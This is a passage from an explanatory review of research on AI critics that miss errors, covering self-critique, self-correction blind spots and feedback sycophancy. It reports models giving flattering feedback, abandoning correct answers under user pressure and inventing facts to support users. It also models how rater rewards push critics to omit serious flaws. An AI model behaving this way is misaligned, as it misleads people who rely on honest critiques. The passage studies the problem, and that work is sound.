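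Shah and colleagues consider this deference related to sycophancy, but the pressure came from a record rather than a user's opinion, and the record had nothing to do with style. A judge can therefore overlook a substantive error it can recognise, even when it is not favouring superficial flaws or deferring to a user's opinion.

Even when the judges correctly identified a replacement, they may have relied partly on surface similarity. Given only the documents, they mostly told replacements from updates, but whenever they mistook an update for a replacement, the two documents had nearly identical titles. Genuine replacements also tended to repeat much of the old document's abstract, while updates did not. An unplanned analysis by Shah and colleagues suggests that the judges treated this resemblance as evidence of replacement. The resemblance was a useful clue in this collection, but a judge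 that relies on it would probably miss a replacement rewritten from scratch under a new title.

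## How models criticise their own writing

When a model critiques and revises its own draft, the style usually improves, but the accuracy often stays the same or gets slightly worse. The most direct evidence comes from literary translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in four models' translations before and after the models revised them. Style improved for all four models, while accuracy fell slightly for three.

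In a self-critique loop, one model writes a draft, critiques it, and revises it. The loop can run for a fixed number of rounds or until the model finds no more flaws. Unless someone adds a search tool, a way to run code or another reader, the model has no more knowledge when it critiques the draft than when it wrote it.

Suppose a model writes this sentence about an imaginary bus route:

> The route, which has a length of 60 km in each direction, is one on which the bus goes out at a speed of 60 km/h and comes back at a speed of 30 km/h, which gives an average speed for the round trip as a whole of 45 km/h.

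The critique calls the sentence long-winded and suggests starting with the result. It also checks the average by adding 60 and 30 and halving the total, and approves the answer. The model revises the text:

> The bus averages 45 km/h over the round trip. It covers the 60 km out at 60 km/h and the 60 km back at 30 km/h.

In the second round, the critique praises the clarity and recommends adding what the average means for the timetable. The model then writes:

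> The bus averages 45 km/h, so the 120 km round trip takes 2 hours 40 minutes. It travels out at 60 km/h and back at 30 km/h.

The prose is much better, but the bus takes one hour to go out and two to come back, so its average speed over the three-hour trip is 40 km/h. Averaging the two speeds works only if the bus spends equal time at each. The second round made the text less accurate, because the model used the wrong average to calculate a journey time that someone might put in a timetable.

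The critic's comments on style were all reasonable. It also checked the figure that mattered, but it missed the error because it repeated the faulty step that had produced the figure.

### Sharing a mistake and favouring one's own text

How much a second look helps depends on why the first attempt went wrong. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 questions wrong. If all ten errors are random slips, a fresh attempt should get about nine of them right, and comparing the two answers would expose the errors. If all ten come from false beliefs or faulty methods, the fresh attempt will repeat them and the critique will confirm the draft.

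Real errors are probably a mixture of slips the model can recognise and errors it can't. A model that reasons at length before answering may already have corrected many of its slips, in which case a larger share of the errors left in the finished draft will be ones it can't recognise. Shared errors would also help to explain why Litvak gained nothing by running the same model three times but a lot by combining different models.

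Favouring one's own text is a separate problem. A model with this bias might be able to solve a problem correctly but still judge its own draft too leniently, either because it wrote the draft or because the style is familiar. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested the effect of style by having models rewrite translations in their own styles without trying to improve them, then comparing the models' scores with an automatic measure of quality. After the rewriting, every model's scores rose relative to that measure, including those of GPT-4 and Gemini, which had previously scored their own output too low.

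You can tell whether a critic is favouring its own work or repeating its own error by putting the same mistake in someone else's text. A critic that calculates the bus's average speed as 45 km/h will approve the figure there too, whereas one that only favours its own work should object. Hiding who wrote the text, or paraphrasing it, might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a critic that averages speeds incorrectly.

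### Early tests on reasoning

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The questions were school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

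| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | Maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
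| Llama 2 | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model did worse after critiquing itself, though some of the smaller drops amount to just a few answers, because all the figures except GPT-3.5's are based on only 200 questions.

Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, but the models may still have found many of their errors. A critic's false alarms matter more when more of the first answers are right. GPT-4 initially got 191 of the 200 maths questions right, so wrongly "correcting" 5% of those answers would have cancelled out the gain from fixing all nine errors.

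How much accuracy the models lost also depended on the instructions. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 had to report any serious problems they found. When Huang and colleagues instead told GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it lost only half a percentage point on each test after two rounds. In other experiments, models found more planted errors when told what to check, but asking a model for problems can also lead it to invent them.

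Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these to stopping revision as soon as an answer key showed that the model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but a key prevents the model from changing correct answers, and repeated guesses at a multiple-choice question will eventually succeed anyway. Another gain came from comparing self-correction with a poor initial prompt. On a writing task with set constraints, a more informative initial prompt scored 81.8 without any critique, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1.

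Several copies of one model also weren't especially good at criticising each other. When copies of ChatGPT debated the maths problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the critique doesn't find the error or because the revision doesn't fix it. Tyen and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested these two steps separately. Models were poor at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could correct them when given the location.

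This suggests that models are worse at finding errors than at fixing them. It also suggests that false beliefs can explain only some of the errors they miss, because a model that fixes an error as soon as someone points to it must have had most of the necessary knowledge. In the bus example, the model might add up the travel times instead if told only that the mistake is in how the draft combines the speeds.

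However, showing a model where a mistake is also reveals that the draft contains one. The model doesn't have to judge whether the draft is correct, and it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Success with this help therefore shows what a model could do with a perfect critic, whereas a real critic would sometimes point it to a correct sentence.

In the later *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the error in a student's maths solution even when given a correct reference solution. The models hadn't written the student's solution, and the reference should have corrected any false belief about the answer, so shared errors or favouritism can't easily explain the misses. If the reference solution takes a different route from the student's, the critic still has to work out which differences are mistakes.

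### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran the most direct test of whether models overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. He put the same wrong answer (such as 1 + 1 = 3) or faulty working either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He then let the model continue and recorded whether it reached the correct answer.

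The questions ranged from trivial ones like this to school maths and harder problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but 20% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for the 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The errors were identical in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

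The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how many errors models miss in a self-critique. A user who states a wrong answer invites a response to it, but nobody asks a model to check the sentence it has just written. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation and doesn't claim that it depends on who wrote the text. Most self-critique loops return the draft in a new message with an instruction to look for faults, which is closer to the condition in which the models did well.

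Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the correct answer in 12% of cases when the error was in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, about the same as the 84% it achieved with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. Tsui found that reasoning models' training data contained far more examples of self-correction.

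But planted errors may be much easier to recognise than a model's own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum for the share the models had the knowledge to catch, although some of the catches may have been luck, since any new prompt can produce a different answer.

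At least 89% of the natural errors therefore went uncorrected even when they no longer appeared to be the model's own. This fits the idea that writer and critic share many errors, but as Tsui points out, the experiment can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct them. An author checking a model's draft can easily paste it into a new conversation, which may help with slips. For other errors, new evidence, such as a calculation or the original source, seems more likely to help.

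### Judging a critique by the correction

*RealCritic* (2025) scores critiques by whether they lead to a correct answer. The critic must produce a correction along with its comments, so a critique that improves the bus paragraph's style but leaves the average at 45 km/h fails. Models are good at sounding perceptive, so it is a considerable advantage that the score doesn't depend on how a critique sounds.

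By this standard, self-critique reduced the average accuracy of five of the six models tested. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but its first answers were oddly poor on two of the tests, so it had more room to improve. This is some evidence that reasoning helps with self-critique, but we can't estimate how much from one model with an odd baseline.

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique was correct. The model may have ignored the critique and solved the problem from scratch. A good critique can also be followed by an incorrect revision if the model can't carry out the repair.

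*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a method that Anthropic developed to make models less harmful. A model criticised its own responses according to written principles and revised them, and the researchers then trained a model on the revisions. When the researchers read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores.

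The instruction to make a response less harmful may have given the model most of the information it needed for the revision. An instruction to make a paragraph more accurate provides much less, because the model still has to find out which claim is false. Success at revising for harmlessness or style is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its own factual errors.

### Style and accuracy after revision

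The study by Tan and colleagues is valuable because it measures style and accuracy separately. Raters read translations of literary texts in seven language pairs without knowing which system had produced them, and marked each error and its severity. Accuracy errors included mistranslations, omissions and invented content; fluency errors included bad grammar; and style errors included awkward phrasing.

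The models revised their translations under several prompts, including a simple request for a better version and a request to list the errors first, as in a self-critique loop. The table shows how much the raters' scores changed on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Revise | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Critique, then revise | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
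| Qwen3-235B | Revise | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Critique, then revise | −1.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Revise | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Critique, then revise | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Revise | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Critique, then revise | −0.6 | +1.5 | +5.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were the least accurate, was the only model that became more accurate. The other three improved in fluency and style but lost a little accuracy.

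Accuracy was better in all four models when they were asked for a critique first, and style improved less. The differences in accuracy are small and may be partly chance, but they suggest that models polish the prose more because of the revision step than because of the critique. A critique that lists errors by type may keep the revision somewhat closer to the meaning.

The critiques themselves were still unreliable. Tan and colleagues compared them with the errors Claude 3.5 Sonnet found in the same translations. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors and Claude listed 643, but only 12% of Claude's matched one of DeepSeek's in category, severity and approximate location. Claude also makes mistakes, so some of the other errors on DeepSeek's list may have been real, but at least one of the two models must have been wrong often.

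DeepSeek changed about a fifth of the words in its translations, and its original confidence in a word predicted no better than chance whether it would change that word. Tan and colleagues infer that models rewrite text in the style they prefer instead of finding and fixing particular errors.

They support this with two measures of how probable the model considers a translation *y*, one with the original text *x* in view and one without it:

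$$s(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x), \qquad s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y)$$

Here |*y*| is the translation's length. After four rounds of revising sentence by sentence, DeepSeek's translations had become more probable as ordinary text (*s*(*y*) rose by 0.057) but less probable as translations of the original (*s*(*y*|*x*) fell by 0.175). The rise fits the idea that revision makes text sound more natural. The fall is weaker evidence, because the model had chosen a first translation that was probable given the original, so almost any edit would probably lower that score.

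In a smaller test, translators compared DeepSeek's first and final versions side by side. They preferred the revised version's fluency in 76.5% of passages and the original's in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revised version in 50.0% and the original in 15.7%, whereas accuracy fell slightly in the larger study. Almost all of the accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where translators preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German. Smoother prose may also have seemed more accurate when the versions were next to each other. Revision doesn't always harm accuracy, but it improves style much more reliably.

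*Pride and Prejudice* reported a similar pattern with older models, whose revisions improved automatic scores for fluency and understandability but not overall quality. Models may revise factual prose differently from literary translations, where style matters unusually much and the model can compare each sentence with the original. When Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek revise its translations without the original, telling it to keep the meaning, Claude's accuracy score fell by 3.8 points while fluency rose by 2.0. A model that revises an essay without its source documents similarly can't check its changes against them.

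Targeted instructions helped somewhat. Prompting DeepSeek to focus on accuracy raised its accuracy score by 1.0 point, whereas a general request to revise lowered it by 0.2. A more capable reviser made a much larger difference to overall quality. Qwen2.5-14B raised the score of its own translations from 64.8 to only 65.1 in one round, whereas DeepSeek raised the same translations to 83.1. When Qwen revised DeepSeek's translations, their score fell from 85.7 to 75.9.

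## Whether critics soften their criticism to please the author

Authors rarely mind corrections to their punctuation but may resent being told that their conclusion is wrong. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a model could learn that people rate small corrections more highly than fatal objections. Small corrections would also make the model's praise more believable, since they show that it processed the text closely enough to find something to correct.

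Sycophancy could explain why the agent in *ProReviewer* left logged inconsistencies out of its reviews. It could also explain why models found more errors when told to look for them, if the instruction signals that the user will welcome criticism. These findings are the best case for blaming sycophancy, but both have other plausible explanations, so testing that explanation requires predictions that the others don't make.

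### What sycophancy would predict

If a critic leaves out substantive errors to please the user, it should leave out more of them when the user claims to have written the text. The number of minor flaws it reports should fall less, because people mind hearing about those less. If the critic leaves out substantive errors because it didn't find them, the user's claim should not change how many it reports.

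| Why a substantive error goes unreported | The user says "I wrote this" | Nobody has a stake in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is pleasing the user | Reports of substantive errors fall more than reports of minor flaws | The preference for minor flaws disappears |
| The critic never found the error | No change | The critic still misses the error |
| The critic goes easy on every text | Little or no change | The critic still omits the error or plays it down |

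Let $S_0$ be the share of substantive errors that a critic reports when users don't mention their connection to the text, and $S_1$ the share when they claim to have written it. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the same shares for minor flaws. The quantity to measure is then

$$D = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0} - \frac{M_0 - M_1}{M_0}.$$

Suppose that the claim of authorship lowers the detection rate from 40% to 20% for substantive errors and from 60% to 54% for minor flaws. The first rate falls by half and the second by a tenth, so *D* is 0.4, as we would expect if the critic were sycophantic. If both rates fall by a quarter, *D* is zero, and the critic has become more lenient but no more superficial.

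Tone needs to be measured separately from content. "This is a pleasant paragraph, but visits fell from 412 to 371, so the conclusion doesn't follow" is kinder than "The conclusion is wrong, because visits fell from 412 to 371", but both give the author the same information. A critique that becomes more positive when the user claims authorship may therefore be just as informative.

### The same text, liked and disliked

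Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of feedback sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five models (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) to comment on 300 short arguments, 400 poems and solutions to maths problems. The first request was neutral. Each of the others added a sentence in which the user claimed to really like the text, really dislike it, have written it, or not have written it.

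GPT-4 then compared each comment with the neutral one and chose the more positive. Feedback positivity is the percentage of comments chosen over the neutral one, which should be about 50% if the added sentence has no effect. Feedback sycophancy is the difference in positivity between feedback to users who appear to favour the text and feedback to users who don't.

All the models adapted their feedback to the user. They were often more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

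The change sometimes went beyond tone. In one example, Claude 2 commented on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its reasoning valid. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 objected that sunlight doesn't contain a true mix of colours and that the sun's uneven spectrum makes it look yellow. The argument is broadly right and the objection is wrong, so the user's dislike led Claude 2 to report a substantive error that wasn't there. The example was chosen for illustration, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

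Sharma and colleagues could have used the 300 arguments for a stricter test, checking whether critics named the fallacy in an argument less often when the user claimed authorship, but they scored only how positive the comments were. They had asked GPT-3.5 to write each argument with a "hidden subtle but serious logical error" and specified the fallacy, such as confusing correlation with causation. They would have had to verify the errors first, because the same instructions also asked for a soundness rating that was sometimes as high as "completely logically sound".

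Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Mini. They ran the model without special instructions and with three personas, each defined by standing instructions. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits and put accuracy above agreement. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. GPT-4o compared each pair of comments in both orders. The table shows how often it judged the feedback more positive than the neutral feedback, excluding ties.

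| The user's statement | No special instructions | Objective persona |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A 2026 model still showed feedback sycophancy. Without special instructions, the positivity of its feedback differed by 92.5 percentage points depending on whether the user liked or disliked the text, and by 33.9 points depending on whether the user claimed or denied writing it. The objective persona roughly halved the second gap. It reduced flattery much more than harshness, since the model still became more negative in about 93% of comparisons when the user disliked the text.

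These percentages show how often feedback became more positive, but not by how much. If the model added "Nice work!" to otherwise identical feedback every time a user claimed authorship, positivity would be close to 100% even though users would still get the same criticism. The results also combine maths solutions, arguments and poems, although only a maths solution can be plainly incorrect.

Neither experiment separates substantive errors from minor flaws, so neither can be used to calculate *D*. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that varies both whether the user wrote the work and the type of flaw it contains, so the central prediction of the sycophancy explanation appears untested.

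### Errors missed with no author to please

The other prediction is easier to check against existing evidence. In most of the planted-error tests, the user asks for a referee report and never claims to have written the paper. Such a user presumably wants to know what is wrong with the paper, so finding the errors would please them. Yet with a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nearly nine in ten of the planted errors.

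Claiming authorship ("I wrote") usually made GPT-5.4 Mini's feedback more positive, whereas denying it ("I did not write") had almost no effect. This suggests that, at least in this test, the model did not assume by default that the person submitting a text had written it. If it had, claiming authorship should have changed the feedback very little, and denying it should have made the feedback much more negative. The passages were short, and the default could be different for a full research paper.

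A model that critiques its own draft in an automatic loop has no human author to please, but it still misses many of the errors. In Tsui's experiments, models were much better at correcting an error in the user's message than the same error in their own unfinished reply. If reluctance to contradict users were the main problem, they should have done worse on the user's errors. But the users in these experiments showed no attachment to the wrong answer, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat someone's thesis.

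Sycophancy towards a particular user therefore can't readily explain most of the misses in these benchmarks. A general habit of praise might explain them, since a model could learn to be encouraging whether or not the author is present. There is some evidence of such a habit. The models in Du and colleagues' study praised the writing of every paper, and those in Alharbi's study gave high scores even to rejected papers, regardless of the authors' affiliations.

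However, a habit of praise doesn't by itself make models favour superficial flaws, because praising a paper's writing hides presentation flaws too. The habit would explain the complaint only if models held back serious criticism in particular, and two results from newer models suggest otherwise. The systems tested by Zubeldia and colleagues reported blatant contradictions more often than typos, and GPT-5 raised a larger share of referees' essential concerns than of their minor ones. Blatant contradictions are conspicuous, which could hide some reluctance to mention them, but a critic that reliably avoided bad news would leave them out first.

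### When the user's opinion affects the checking

A user's opinion can also affect whether a model finds an error. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions and added a short remark from an imaginary student, such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, fell by 15 percentage points when the student suggested a wrong answer and rose by about as much when the suggestion was correct. The difference between the two cases was about 30 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 8 for GPT-4o.

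The models could reply only with a letter, so they couldn't work through the problem or write a critique. But a model that adopts a student's wrong answer can't tell the student that the answer is wrong. Greater capability didn't fully solve the problem, since GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned 6.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

A user's view can also sway models when they judge code. *Code smells* are signs of poor design, such as an overlong function, that make a program harder to maintain without stopping it from working. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), prompts that suggested a verdict changed the models' decisions about the same code in up to 72% of cases. Code smells are less serious than bugs, so this influence can evidently extend to fairly minor faults. The sycophancy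 explanation is right only if the influence is stronger for serious faults, which this experiment didn't test.

Models usually switch to a user's wrong suggestion less often when they reason step by step before answering. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without this reasoning. Of the questions that OpenAI's o3-mini had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion on 5.5% without the reasoning and 1.3% with it. The rate fell from 38% to 8% for Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, but rose from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

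In some cases, Feng and colleagues found that the reasoning itself contained calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions that supported the user's answer. This complicates the predictions, because the user's opinion could cause a critic to miss an error. A reader would see a wrong sum in the critique's working and conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic. To test whether the opinion caused the mistake, one can run the same check without it and see whether the sum is correct.

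A model may also agree with a user because the user's argument misled it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a section headed "My take" to each problem, in which the user argued for a wrong answer. Average performance fell by 7% relative to the original when the researchers wrote a deliberately fallacious justification, and by 34% when they reused a mistaken but plausible one that a model had written. The user wanted the same thing in both cases, so the larger drop probably came from the quality of the argument.

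This matters for critiques because a draft is usually a plausible argument for its own conclusion. A critic may accept a false claim in a well-written essay because the essay is persuasive, whoever wrote it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) could help to separate persuasion from a desire to please, since some of its prompts have a lookup tool endorse the wrong answer. A model has no reason to flatter a tool, so if it accepts a wrong answer from a tool as readily as from a person, a desire for the person's approval is an unlikely explanation. The judges in Shah and colleagues' study deferred to a faulty official record, which they had no reason to flatter either.

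### Whether people reward softer criticism

The sycophancy explanation also assumes that people prefer critics who spare them bad news. Sharma and colleagues found partial support for this in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

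The researchers then wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. They scored possible answers with the preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned to predict which answers people (and in some cases another model) would prefer. It scored convincing answers that endorsed the misconception above short, factual corrections 95% of the time. But the corrections gave no explanation, while each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually favoured it, though it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions.

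Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they had no internet access to check the facts. Their mistakes show that raters can believe a persuasive falsehood, which is different from an author resenting criticism. Explaining the error can help a critic be both honest and well rated.

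Naveed and Fain studied how people respond when a model disagrees with them. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4 Mini. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona about 0.8 points lower for respect than the standard version, which had no special instructions, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. But in a separate test, in which a user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the objective persona ended up with the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

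Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its disagreement, because its instructions changed both. The participants were also discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week. An author might be grateful to learn that a table contradicts the abstract, particularly before a referee sees the paper.

In a second study, on writing feedback, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one to a shop about receiving the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then asked their assigned version of the model for feedback at least twice and revised the emails themselves. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback.

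| Version | Average gain in score | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| No special instructions | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The emails improved slightly with every persona. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in final quality between the personas. Users of the objective persona added the most words, but only the difference from the mildly sycophantic persona was statistically significant.

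These results do not show that sycophantic feedback is harmless. A complaint about headphones is unlikely to contain the kind of substantive error a flattering critic might hide, because the writer knows what they ordered and what arrived. A critic could mostly improve the email's tone, grammar and coverage of the required points, and every version had instructions to comment on such things. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 0.18 points from the objective persona relative to the standard version, which is more than half of the average gain of 0.30. Reports with contradictory data or business plans with faulty sums would be a better test.

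### Why sycophancy scores depend on the wording

Even a large sycophancy score can be hard to interpret, because it is usually the difference between a model's responses to a biased prompt and a neutral one, and so depends as much on the neutral prompt as on the biased one. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) demonstrated this with 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The study compared how often models agreed with a neutral question and with a version ending in "right?", which invites agreement. Models could answer only yes or no, and the study tested both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one of them would cancel out.

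| Neutral question | Agreed with neutral question | Agreed with "right?" | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (only Luna named) | 48% | 41% | −7.1 points |
| Is Luna the better choice? (both names given) | 31% | 29% | −1.4 points |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | −17.0 points |

The models strongly resist a user who fishes for agreement according to the last measure, but are nearly indifferent according to the second. Both measures cover the same models, except for three that had no data for the second wording. Most of the difference between the results comes from how often the models agreed with the neutral question. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an extreme case. Its agreement fell by 51 points with the last wording but could hardly fall with the second, because it had agreed with only 2% of the neutral questions there.

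Resistance to "right?" didn't extend to other ways of stating the same preference. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. "I wrote this essay" is probably closer to "I've settled on Luna" than to "right?", since it expresses commitment without requesting a particular reply. A model that resists "right?" might therefore still flatter authors, although Parikh didn't test feedback on texts.

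A low detection rate can hide sycophancy in critiques. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, so a user's claim to be the author could lower that rate by at most 12 points. With the longest prompt, it found 37%, so the rate could fall by up to 37 points. A researcher who used only the short prompt might conclude that the model was hardly sycophantic, when it was missing most of the errors anyway.

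In Naveed and Fain's feedback test, when users said they liked a text, feedback became more positive 94.7% of the time without special instructions but only 90.4% with the strongly sycophantic persona. Naveed and Fain take this to mean that the standard version was even more responsive to liking. But the difference may arise because the test compares each persona's feedback with its own neutral feedback. A persona instructed to validate the user will tend to praise a text before hearing that the user likes it, which leaves less room for its feedback to become more positive.

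The biased prompt can also make results misleading if it changes more than one thing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models had given way more when a user objected before they answered than afterwards. At the two mildest levels of objection, only the earlier objection named the answer the user wanted. The researchers added a version in which the later objection also named an answer. In five tests with small open-weight models, naming an answer made the model follow the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests.

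The standard feedback test has a similar weakness. A user who says "I really like the argument" has stated a verdict, but the model has to infer one from "I wrote the argument". This could account for some of the difference between 94.7% and 79.5% in Naveed and Fain's results, so they don't show that models respond more to users' tastes than to their feelings as authors. "I wrote" also changes what help would be useful. An author can revise the text, so suggestions and encouragement make more sense than they would for someone deciding whether to trust it.

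Gupta and colleagues also moved an instruction about how to format the reply from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave way 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so its position may not be the whole cause. But if a detail like this can move two models in opposite directions, a ranking of models based on one template isn't very reliable.

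Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the behaviours the company investigated. In separate work on personal advice, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for cases such as Claude agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. A good result on personal advice wouldn't guarantee honest critiques, because a model can show more of one kind of sycophancy without showing more of another. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic personas validated users equally often in a test of social advice (94% of the time), but the stronger one accepted the user's assumptions more often (72% against 59%) and abandoned correct answers far more readily.

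An experiment on critiques would have to measure omitted errors directly. Researchers could plant substantive errors and presentation flaws in the same texts, then ask for feedback while describing the user as the author, as someone who didn't write the text, or not at all. They would need several wordings of each request, including one in which the author explicitly asks for any error that would invalidate the argument. If the critic still left out errors it reported to other users, the explicit request would not have been enough to overcome the softening. Researchers could also use unaltered copies to test whether saying the user isn't the author makes the critic more accurate or just more hostile, as in the example about sunlight.

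*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) already uses part of this design. It generated feedback on 600 school essays, varying the description of the student while keeping each essay the same, and required every comment to include the passage it was about. Those passages would make it easy to check which planted flaws the critic had reported. The study did not plant flaws in the essays or include a user who claimed to be the author.

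It would also help to record where the critique mentions each error and how clearly it describes it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines the position, phrasing and frequency of corrections when users state falsehoods in five languages, and its title describes the models' responses as ambiguous and ineffective. Most benchmarks would count an error as detected even if the critique mentioned it in the ninth bullet point as something the author "may wish to revisit", where the author could easily miss it.

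## How training shapes the flaws a critic reports

Training can make a critic favour superficial flaws even when there is no author to please. Developers often have people rate a model's critiques, then train the model to write the kind they rate highly. Raters can confirm a misspelling in seconds but may need an hour to confirm an error in reasoning. A correct objection to the argument can therefore get a lower rating than a correct remark about spelling.

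### Rewards for what raters can check

Suppose a rater gives *w* points to a comment they confirm, takes off one point if they find it wrong, and gives nothing if they don't check it. If they check with probability *v*, and the comment is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$E = v\,[\,p\,w-(1-p)\,].$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Comment | Chance of a check (*v*) | Chance it is right (*p*) | Points if confirmed (*w*) | Expected reward |
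|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 100% | 98% | 1 | 0.96 |
| Flaw in the argument | 40% | 70% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Flaw in the argument, worth more | 40% | 70% | 3 | 0.72 |
| Flaw in the argument, always checked | 100% | 70% | 3 | 1.80 |

Reporting the misspelling earns more reward even when raters value the serious flaw three times as highly. Reporting the serious flaw would then earn more only if raters checked it at least 54% of the time.

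A critic with room for both comments should make both, since each has a positive expected reward. It will leave out the serious one if the critique has to be short or if raters dislike objections they can't follow. If raters take off 0.3 points for each objection they don't check, the reward in the second row falls to −0.02, so the critic does better by leaving the flaw out.

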